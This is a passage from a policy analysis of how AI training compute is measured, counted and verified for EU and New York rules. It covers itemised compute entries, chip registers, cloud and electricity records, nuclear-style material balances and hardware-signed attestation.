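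Utilisation also changes during training. It tends to be lower in reinforcement learning, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In the example, reinforcement learning took 20 million of the 70 million chip-hours. If the developer assumed 20 percent utilisation for that stage, it would get 8.64 × 10^25 in total. The Commission tells developers to apply the formula separately to each period when the number of chips changes, and it makes sense to do the same when utilisation changes.

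The two methods are usually not independent, because engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the count from the model by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed. Putting that utilisation back into the hardware formula returns the original count. The hardware formula can check the count only if utilisation comes from another source, such as signed measurements from the chips. Even without one, officials can ask whether the implied utilisation is plausible. If this developer had reported 2 × 10^25 operations, the implied utilisation would have been about 8 percent of peak, low enough to need an explanation.

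### How much error the rules allow

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The developer must also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. For the example model, any figure from 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.44 × 10^26 would be close enough. This makes little difference in the EU, where the whole range is far above the threshold of 10^25. In New York, the range runs from well below the threshold to well above it, and the state's definition of a frontier model includes no margin of error. Even the 10 percent tolerance that McKernon and colleagues proposed wouldn't settle whether this model exceeds New York's threshold.

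Rounding causes a similar problem. A notice to the Commission must give the figure to two significant digits, so this model would appear as 1.0 × 10^26. An official in New York could not tell from that number whether the developer had to register.

The Commission chose a wide margin partly because the first estimate is due early. Developers are supposed to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring actual use. A thirty percent margin is reasonable for a forecast but generous for a finished run, when the developer knows how many tokens it processed and how long its chips ran. A registry could ask for a forecast first and a final figure later, with a tighter margin for the final figure.

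### Which operations belong to the model

Two developers can apply both formulas correctly and still report figures that aren't comparable, because they included different work. New York counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission goes further and counts, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest rule, which counts all the compute the developer used in producing the final system, except for openly available resources and work that only reduces risks to society.

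All three count later training, so it is the easiest case. In the EU, everything a provider does after the large pre-training run belongs to the same model, even if the provider sells the result under a new name, so the compute figure in an existing entry should rise as training continues. The European Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that telling whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details. Outsiders therefore can't work out from product names how many entries a company should have.

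Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including samples the developer discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose three trillion of the example model's 30 trillion training tokens were synthetic, a model of the same size generated them, and the developer kept one sample in ten. The developer then generated 30 trillion tokens at two operations per parameter per token, which adds 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If it published the data, it could leave this compute out. Casper and colleagues see a similar loophole in their own exception for open resources, and suggest counting anything the developer itself released shortly before, for example within six months.

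The largest differences come from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student with 40 billion parameters might, for instance, train on 10 trillion tokens that the example model generated.

- The student's own training takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations. New York would probably count only this. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original Act covered distilled models and the final version leaves them out.
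- The Commission would add the 8 × 10^24 operations that the teacher used to write the text, if the text is private. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold.
- Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's training as well, for a total of 1.11 × 10^26.

The highest of these figures is 46 times the lowest. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. They supported the Commission's draft guidelines because the draft counted the compute used to train teacher models, but the Commission dropped that rule from the final text. Counting teachers' compute seems better for judging how much compute a project used, but one teacher trained with a lot of compute could push dozens of small student models above a threshold, including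 some that are not very capable.

Abandoned runs are harder to check. Suppose the developer scraps a first attempt at pre-training after nine trillion tokens, or 2.16 × 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can leave out these operations if their only benefit was what its staff learned, but must count them if the next run starts from the scrapped run's weights. Only the developer's internal records would show which happened. Casper and colleagues object that leaving out discarded branches lets developers hide a substantial part of a project, although they accept that basic research will always be a grey area.

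Casper and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about recomputation, which they would count and the Commission lets developers leave out. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Doing this throughout raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight, so pre-training the example model would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations instead of 7.2 × 10^25.

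Merging models, for example by averaging their weights, takes almost no computation. The Commission therefore adds up the training compute of all the models that went into the merger, so two separately trained models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each count as one model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP once merged. Without this rule, a company could train a model in parts and never report a large run.

When one firm modifies another's model, the Commission generally treats the modifying firm as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 3.36 × 10^25 operations. If the modifying firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the example model's limit. A firm could therefore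 become a regulated provider merely because the original developer kept its figure secret, which is a practical reason to publish compute entries.

New York's position on firms that retrain another company's model is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that firms which only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, but retraining a model goes beyond these activities. Because the state adds fine-tuning compute to that of the original training run, a firm that lightly retrained another company's very large model could end up with a frontier model, even though it contributed only a tiny share of the compute.

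### Who can fix a single method

The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Article 53(5) of the AI Act also lets the Commission adopt a binding act that sets out how developers must measure and calculate the figures in their technical documentation. RTR's *Companion legislation*, an overview by the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator from some time after July 2025, reported that the Commission had not used this power. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

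DIGIT, the office that runs New York's register, could probably settle some of these questions by making rules. It might adopt the Commission's list of what counts, which would spare developers a second calculation. But the office can't change the definition in the statute, so it could do little to change how distillation is counted.

### What an itemised entry would look like

A single compute total doesn't show which activities a developer counted or how it estimated them. Casper and colleagues propose that developers file an itemised report that an auditor can check, much as companies file financial accounts. For each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, the developer would describe the work and its purpose, and say whether it relied on open resources or served only to reduce risk. The developer would also report the compute and cost of each activity, show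 the calculation, and explain any estimates. The proposal allows reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, and calls on regulators to publish acceptable methods and margins for them.

An entry built on this plan could start with the developer, the model and every name the company sells it under. It would then give the total and active parameters, the tokens processed, the chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation, and how the developer measured utilisation. The activities would come next. The table fills them in for the example model, based on the assumptions that a chip-hour costs $2, that utilisation was 40 percent throughout and that the developer used no open resources.

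| Activity | Calculation | Operations | Cost | New York | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 400 billion × 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | $100 million | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 400 billion × 9 trillion | 2.88 × 10^25 | $40 million | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, one sample in ten kept | 2 × 400 billion × 30 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | $33 million | Unclear | Counts | Counts |
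| Scrapped run, no weights reused | 6 × 400 billion × 9 trillion | 2.16 × 10^25 | $30 million | Unclear | Does not count | Counts |
| Training to refuse criminal requests | 6 × 400 billion × 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | $0.2 million | Counts | Counts | Exempt |

The total is at least 1.01 × 10^26 in New York, 1.2 × 10^26 under the Commission's guidelines and 1.5 × 10^26 under the broad rule. Officials who have the individual items can calculate any of these totals themselves, and a regulator that changes its rule doesn't have to ask every company to file again. In a ledger, each new round of training would get its own dated line.

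The entry includes a cost column because Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for compute and money, either of which would trigger the rules. With only one threshold, a developer can stay under it by shifting between human-written data, which is expensive but takes no computation, and synthetic data, which is cheap but takes a lot. Invoices also help when a company buys answers from someone else's model and cannot know how many operations they took.

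The exemption for safety work is the easiest part of the scheme to abuse. It exists so that developers don't cut safety work to stay below a threshold, but a company could label ordinary fine-tuning as risk reduction. Casper and colleagues would require the company to justify each claim in a form that an auditor can examine. The Commission's exemption is narrower. It covers only tests that don't improve the model, so any training that changes the model's parameters counts toward the total. This rule is simpler to check, and the example suggests that it adds little to an honest developer's total, since the refusal training adds only about 0.1 percent.

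An itemised entry is still a nominal one until somebody checks it, and outsiders have little information to check it with. They need the parameter and token counts, or the chip-hours and utilisation, to repeat the calculation. The Commission could work through its eight examples, all small models, because these details were available, in some cases from documents the developers had released. Companies with closed frontier models often withhold them, and it is unclear whether any outside estimate for the closed models of 2026 is precise enough to test a reported figure. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two would expose a company that reported a tenth of its compute, but it couldn't settle a case like the earlier example. Evidence from chip purchases, electricity use and cloud records may narrow the range of estimates.

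### Whether training compute still indicates risk

Even an accurate figure may be a poor guide to what a model can do, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argued using the example of small reasoning models. McKernon and colleagues cite a rate of efficiency gains at which a developer could match the example model two years later with an eighth to a sixth of the computation, or about 1.3 to 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That would be far below New York's threshold but still above the EU's.

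Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that these methods, software for using tools, and techniques for shrinking models to run on ordinary computers have made it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. In his illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. He gives no measurements to support these figures, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

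Better counting rules would deal with part of the problem. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who found four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. Three are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a trained model into a larger one. These all build on earlier training, and the Commission's rule on reused weights would bring much of it back into the total. The fourth is to use more computation for each answer, which no rule for counting training compute can include.

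Defenders of thresholds reply that training compute only has to pick out models for a closer look. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy, but prefers it because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Ansari agrees that thresholds remain useful for a first screening, but thinks they cannot regulate what happens after training. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, whom he cites, is more sceptical and considers the relationship between training compute and risk too unstable to rely on.

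The filter argument is persuasive if models that cross the threshold are then examined more closely. A weak model that crosses it then creates only some paperwork for its developer and some work for an official. In the EU, a company that gives notice must assess and reduce the risks of its model. New York's register doesn't lead to any examination of the model, although the law imposes other duties on the same developers. The filter also misses dangerous models below the threshold, so regulators need another way to find them, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities.

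### Whether to record inference compute

Ansari found that the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the emerging British code all attach no obligation to inference compute. Including a running total of inference compute in the entry would mostly measure popularity, and a dangerous model with few users would have a very low total. The example model uses two operations per active parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If it handled a trillion tokens a day, its inference compute would exceed its training compute in about four months, without the model becoming any more capable.

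A more useful entry would record how much computation the developer allowed per task when testing the model for dangerous abilities, and the most a customer can buy per task. Suppose the developer tested single answers of up to 10,000 tokens, which take about 8 × 10^15 operations each, while customers can pay for a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each. The customer can then use ten thousand times as much computation as the testers did, so a reassuring test result is weak evidence about what the model can do for that customer.

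Neither figure requires reading users' queries, which avoids the privacy problem that Ansari sees in monitoring each inference call. Officials could check the customer limit by opening an account and trying to exceed it. An open-weight model has no such limit to record, because anyone who downloads it can run it for as long as they can pay for the chips.

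## Checking reported compute against chips, electricity and cloud records

A developer can misstate how much computation it used, but other companies hold records of the number of chips it ran, the electricity they drew and the rent it paid for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or find undeclared training runs.

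### The compute balance

A compute balance compares the computation that a developer's chips could have done over a period with the computation it has declared. It applies the hardware formula for a single run to everything the developer owns or rents:

R = (N × L × H × U) − W

Here N is the number of chips the developer has, L is the length of the whole period in seconds, H is the chips' peak speed, U is their average utilisation over that period, W is the total declared work, and R is the unexplained remainder.

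A developer with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, could perform 3.15 × 10^27 operations in a year (31.5 million seconds) at full speed, or about 1.26 × 10^27 at 40 percent utilisation. Suppose the developer declares 3 × 10^26 for a large training run, 3.6 × 10^26 for smaller runs and experiments, and 4.2 × 10^26 for answering users' queries. These add up to 1.08 × 10^27, which leaves 1.8 × 10^26 unaccounted for, enough to train an undeclared model well above New York's threshold. But if the chips averaged 34 percent utilisation, nothing would be left over.

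A hidden run of 10^26 operations would be only 8 percent of this developer's yearly total, or 3.2 percentage points of utilisation. A developer that achieved 43.2 percent utilisation but reported 40 could therefore hide the run. The tolerable error falls to 4 percent, or 1.6 points, with 200,000 chips, and to 0.8 percent with a million. The check therefore gets weaker as developers get bigger, and regulators most want to check the biggest ones. It is also weaker for the EU's threshold of 10^25, which is 0.8 percent of the total even with 100,000 chips.

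Officials could avoid part of the argument about utilisation by counting chip-hours rather than operations. A cluster's scheduling software normally records which chips each job used and for how long, so every chip-hour either belongs to a job or was idle. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million of the year's 876 million chip-hours, or 8 percent. To hide the run, the developer would have to add those hours to its declared jobs or list working chips as idle. Adding them all to one job would make that job's utilisation look implausibly low, but spreading them across thousands of jobs would look like ordinary inefficiency.

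Shorter periods help more. If all 100,000 chips worked on the hidden run, they would finish it in 29 days, and a balance for that month would show nearly the whole cluster unaccounted for. To hide the run from monthly balances, a developer would have to spread it thinly, for example over 8,000 chips for a year, and by then the model might be out of date.

The developer could also declare the hidden run as something else, such as inference, and the compute accounts would then balance exactly. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, 10^26 operations correspond to 125 trillion tokens of answers, which would bring in $250 million at $2 per million tokens. Officials could ask for records of those sales. The false label would be hardest to detect if the developer claimed the inference was for free or internal use, which produces no invoices.

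### A register of chips

Officials need to know N before they can do any of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of compute supply, with a chain of custody for chips and identity checks on buyers. The proposal is meant to make it possible to pause large training runs. That goes far beyond what a registry of developers is for, but the same records would serve both purposes. An entry could give a chip's serial number, type, owner and location, with a new dated line whenever the chip is sold, moved or scrapped.

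A chip register is practical because few companies make advanced AI chips. It would let officials find out how many chips a developer has, and their peak speed, without asking the developer. Officials could check the register by comparing makers' shipments with owners' reports. But small errors matter a great deal. If makers shipped five million chips in a year and 1 percent were missing from the register, those 50,000 chips could do about 6 × 10^26 operations a year.

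An unregistered chip is also harder to detect than a false utilisation figure. If the developer in the example left 8,000 chips off the register and used them for the hidden run, the balance would omit both their capacity and their work, and the figures for the other chips would still add up.

Smuggling takes some chips out of official view. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Senator Mike Rounds's office, cited in the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, referred to at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. If a chip costs $30,000, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, which could do roughly 4 × 10^25 operations in a year. Three such purchases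 would be enough to train an unregistered model above New York's threshold.

The Senate passed Rounds's bill in May 2026, and it then still needed the House's approval. The bill would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports and require officials to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days.

### Export controls and location reports

The United States seems to have no general register of AI chips, but by December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some of the records that one would need. The Chip Security Act would make exporters help verify that advanced chips sent abroad have not gone to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher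 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes software, firmware and hardware as well as periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose among them. The text doesn't force chipmakers to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and the Commerce secretary could waive some requirements that would harm US competitiveness. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diverted chips.

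Companies have disputed whether location tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chip designer Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later announcement is better evidence than either statement. Around the start of December, the company said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits.

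These rules would be of limited help to a registry because they cover only chips sent abroad, so a developer with 100,000 chips in Texas wouldn't appear in the records. A location report also doesn't show what a chip is computing or who has rented it. Export licences have the same limits. A separate bill, which the committee advanced by 42 votes to 2 in January, would require a licence to export or re-export certain chips (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). That would give officials a record of the first foreign buyer and of any resale the buyer discloses.

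### Cloud providers' customer records

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has its own records of their use. To run the service and bill the customer, it records the type and number of chips, how they are connected and how many hours the customer used them. It often records power draw and network traffic too. Ansari thinks these records can already be used for monitoring. An invoice for 69 million chip-hours, or about $139 million at $2 an hour, would be hard to reconcile with a registry entry of 2 × 10^25 operations.

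Each cloud provider has records only of the compute it supplies. Splitting a single pre-training run between providers is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer can easily use different providers for different stages. It might generate synthetic data with one, pre-train with another and do reinforcement learning with a third. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, suggest that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a registry, somebody would also have to add up the totals from all providers, and each provider would have to establish who owns the customer, since a developer could rent through several subsidiaries.

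Billing records don't show what the customer was computing. Ansari describes software that recognises AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and chip activity. Suppose a provider uses it on 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and it misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others. Officials could tell the two apart with some phone calls. The bigger problem is that nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work, which a developer with an undeclared training run has good reason to do.

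Many of the largest developers own data centres or belong to companies that do, so much of their computation has no independent provider whose records could be checked. When they do rent, the owner's and tenant's accounts must match. If the owner lists a million chip-hours as rented out, the tenant must list the same million. Otherwise, those chip-hours may be counted twice or not at all.

Matching is harder across borders. The revoked Executive Order 14110 would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese companies' access to large clusters, and the AI Overwatch Act, attached to the same defence bill, has further provisions on renting chips in overseas data centres. Such rules give providers a reason to identify their customers, but they don't appear to require a provider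 in Malaysia to tell officials in New York that a New York developer has rented its chips.

### Electricity and the EU's data-centre reports

Electricity use is hard to hide. If each of the 100,000 chips accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts and uses about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The example cluster uses more than 900 times as much.

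An electricity meter reading is useful for checking the number of chips at a site. If a developer has registered 70,000 chips and the site draws enough power for 100,000, officials should ask what the rest of the power is for. Meter readings are a poor guide to utilisation, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. Changes in the weather and the cooling could easily hide the difference between 40 and 43 percent utilisation.

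Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would mistake other work for training, so officials couldn't yet base an accusation on power data. It may be more useful for finding undeclared data centres, since large ones also show up in infrared images.

Since 2024, the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and other facts to a European database. A 500-kilowatt site could hold only a few hundred AI chips, so any site used for frontier training should be well above the threshold. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35 percent, reported in the first round. In Germany, 335 of an estimated 456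 sites reported, but in Ireland only 18 of 123 did, and six countries had no usable figures.

The true compliance rate is unknown. The estimate of 2,199 sites includes some too small to be covered, and only 608 of the 770 that reported were above 500 kilowatts. No member state could give full information on how many data centres it had. A chip or electricity register for AI would have the same problem unless officials first compiled a list of sites from planning permits, grid connections or sales records.

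The data were also poor. The assessors judged 76.8 percent of participating sites reliable, but they tested only whether the figures were plausible and did not read any meters. Sites did worst on full-load hours, which is roughly a site's yearly energy use divided by its installed power. This is the scheme's closest measure of utilisation, and only 68.7 percent of sites passed. Many of the others had implied values below 50 hours a year or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Since fewer sites passed this test than were judged reliable overall, some must have failed it and still counted as reliable.

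The installed-power figures look particularly unreliable. About 700 sites gave a usable figure, and these averaged 17 megawatts per site, or more than 12 gigawatts in total. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), puts the capacity of all the EU's data centres at 12 gigawatts in 2025, and a third of the sites can hardly hold all of it. The same sites reported energy use equivalent to an average draw of only 2.3 megawatts each, so a few operators probably entered their installed power in the wrong unit.

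Some of this would be easy to fix. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the assessment, said in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* that some operators had reported more electricity for their computers than for the whole site. He wants the system to flag such entries immediately. That would catch typing errors but not plausible numbers entered to deceive officials.

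A harder problem is that more than half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, where the operator supplies space, power and cooling to tenants who own the servers. The operator knows the site's electricity use but often not what the tenants' servers are doing, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it knows. The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, said the duty to collect server data from tenants had "proved to be unworkable". It also asked for separate measures for ordinary servers and those built around AI chips. An AI registry should therefore require the tenant to report its chips and the operator to report the electricity.

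Outsiders can check very little of this. By late 2025 only 44 of the 186 large data centres in the Netherlands had public electricity figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026) describes an EU confidentiality clause, added after industry lobbying, that lets companies keep figures for individual sites from the public. Rating rules that the Commission adopted in September 2026 would give each reporting site a public efficiency label by August 2027, but would not publish its total electricity use, which a compute balance needs. Officials with access to the database could still use its figures, but it is unclear whether those who enforce the AI Act have that access.

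### Site inspection

Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and compare a cluster's job records with its electricity bills. They don't have to look at every chip. If a developer has secretly moved 8 percent of its registered chips to another building, an inspector who picks 36 serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. To find unregistered chips, the inspector would pick machines on the floor and look them up in the register. Neither check would reveal an undeclared second building.

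Rehman, who writes as a layperson with no legal experience, objects that the Chip Security Act's committee text provides only for "periodic" audits. A company that knows the date can move equipment before the auditors arrive, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits. This objection seems right, because a company that had sold some chips illegally might quite easily borrow replacements from another site before a scheduled audit, though moving thousands of chips out for a day would be expensive.

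Inspectors also arrive after the computation has happened. Chips that trained a secret model months earlier look the same as chips that stood idle, so inspectors have to rely on job records, which the developer keeps and could have altered or deleted.

### How nuclear inspectors account for missing material

Ansari suggests judging AI verification by the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Under this standard, cheating doesn't have to be impossible, but it has to be likely to leave evidence. The IAEA relies partly on a balance much like the one for compute. The operator of a nuclear plant declares how much material it had at the start of a period, measures what comes in and goes out, and then measures what is left:

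MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Material unaccounted for" (MUF) is rarely zero even when nobody has stolen anything, because every measurement has error and material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors calculate the standard error of the MUF and investigate when the MUF is too large for measurement error to explain. A loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

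The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. At a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, it usually expects a standard error of about 1 percent of the material handled. For a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, so a yearly balance would reliably reveal only a loss of more than 260 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals, their own samples and more frequent balances.

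By the same arithmetic, reliably detecting a hidden run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips requires a standard error of no more than 3 × 10^25. Officials would have to know average utilisation to within about one percentage point. With a million chips, they would have to know it to within a tenth of a point, and even the nuclear industry's 1 percent standard would be far too loose. The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If a developer slightly understates utilisation on every job, the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

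A Japanese case shows how operators can resolve a discrepancy. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, nearly nine times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The operator said that powder had stuck inside the sealed glove boxes used to make the fuel. Instruments outside the boxes could estimate the amount, but an error of 12 percent could have hidden enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator eventually stopped production, dismantled old glove boxes and recovered the powder. By late 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms, at a reported cost of about $100 million.

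In 2005, a shortfall in the accounts at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant helped prompt staff to inspect a sealed cell with a camera. They found that a pipe had leaked unnoticed for months, releasing 83 cubic metres of liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium.

In both cases the material still existed, so staff could look for it. A compute balance has no closing stock to measure. The trained model may survive, but its files do not reliably show how many operations its training took, and the developer can copy them to another country. An official who finds 10^26 operations unaccounted for can only go back to the logs, bills and witnesses. Ordinary losses are also much larger. At 40 percent utilisation, chips lose 60 percent of their peak capacity in normal operation, whereas a nuclear plant's operator would have to explain a loss of even a few percent.

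Borders also make computation harder to track than plutonium. Plutonium has to be physically transported, and under IAEA safeguards the sender's records should match the receiver's, whereas a developer can rent chips abroad while moving only data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that verification will probably require international cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Renting chips abroad makes cooperation more urgent, since a country can have perfect records of the chips on its territory and still miss most of its developers' computation.

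The comparison with nuclear accounting works better for chips than for the operations they perform. At most nuclear power stations, inspectors count numbered fuel assemblies instead of weighing loose material, so a discrepancy means that a particular item is missing. Officials could count chips the same way, using a nearly exact register that an inspector could test with a few dozen serial numbers. The balance of operations would remain rough, but it could still expose a developer that had declared only half its computation. To find a single run at the threshold among a million chips, officials would need much better measurements of what each chip did.

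## Compute measurements signed by the hardware

Chips could supply compute measurements themselves through hardware attestation. An attestation is a statement about a chip's state or activity, signed with a secret key held in the chip. Officials would then get the figure from the chip rather than from the developer's records, provided nobody had tampered with the chip.

### From a chip to a registry entry

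*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first steps. A security module in the chip creates two linked keys. The private key stays in the chip, and officials receive the public key before any measuring begins. Meters count clock cycles or another sign of activity, ideally inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The chip signs the count with its private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the count came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

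A registry could treat each signed count as a receipt. The receipt would state the chip's serial number, the period, the number of operations and a sequence number that only increases, so that officials could spot a missing or repeated receipt. The operator would combine the receipts from every chip in a training run and file them with its compute entry. Officials would check the signatures, look up the serial numbers in a chip register, add up the counts and see whether the total fits the developer's compute balance.

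The example model from earlier used 35,000 chips for 2,000 hours. With one receipt per chip per hour, it would produce 70 million receipts of about 1.44 × 10^18 operations each, for a total of 1.008 × 10^26. Nobody would have to assume 40 percent utilisation, the figure that determined whether this model crossed New York's threshold, but only if the meter counts operations. A meter that counts clock cycles shows how long the chip ran, so utilisation would still have to be assumed.

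The signed total can also differ from the legal one because it would include recomputation, which the European Commission lets developers leave out. Crashed and scrapped runs produce receipts too, so officials would need an itemised entry to reconcile the two totals. A simple meter also doesn't record which model the chip was training. A developer could file some of a large run's receipts under a smaller model without changing the overall total.

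Some developers will not want to reveal exactly how much compute they used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips combine their signed records into a single statement that a model's training took fewer than a given number of operations. This would establish whether the developer has to register, but the compute field would remain blank.

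### What kind of work the chips did

O'Gara and colleagues treat the amount of computation, the kind of workload and the contents of a training run as separate claims because each needs different technology to verify. A meter is enough to measure the amount. Recognising the kind of workload is harder, but officials need to know it because 10^26 operations used to answer customers' questions don't count towards a training threshold.

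Software can recognise AI training from signals such as power draw and network traffic, but a developer could disguise them by adding pointless work or dividing the job among data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) instead suggests limiting what the chips can do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an external link that is too slow for training, though fast enough for text answers. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

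This barrier is weakening. Ansari reports that start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, but the methods are improving. Training also can't be cleanly separated from answering in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text. Chips restricted to text generation could have done the part of the example model's training that took it past New York's threshold.

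### Repeating part of a training run

To establish what a particular run contained, an inspector can repeat some of it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already proposed checking only some of the steps between saved copies of a model, and noted that checking fewer steps gives less assurance. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned the idea into a plan for regulators:

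1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the model weights in the chip's memory and records a hash of them. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the file changes.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which contains the settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and regular checkpoints (saved copies of all the weights).
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes, and asks for the transcript that explains each one.
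4. The inspector loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one with the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer saved.

The results will rarely match exactly. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different answer, and the differences accumulate. Inspectors therefore measure how far apart the results are:

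E = d(R, B) ÷ ½[d(R, A) + d(B, A)]

A is the starting checkpoint, B is the developer's next checkpoint, R is the inspector's result, and d is the distance between two sets of weights. If training moved the weights by 10 units and B and R are 0.1 units apart, E is 1 percent. Repeating an honestly reported segment several times shows how large E normally is.

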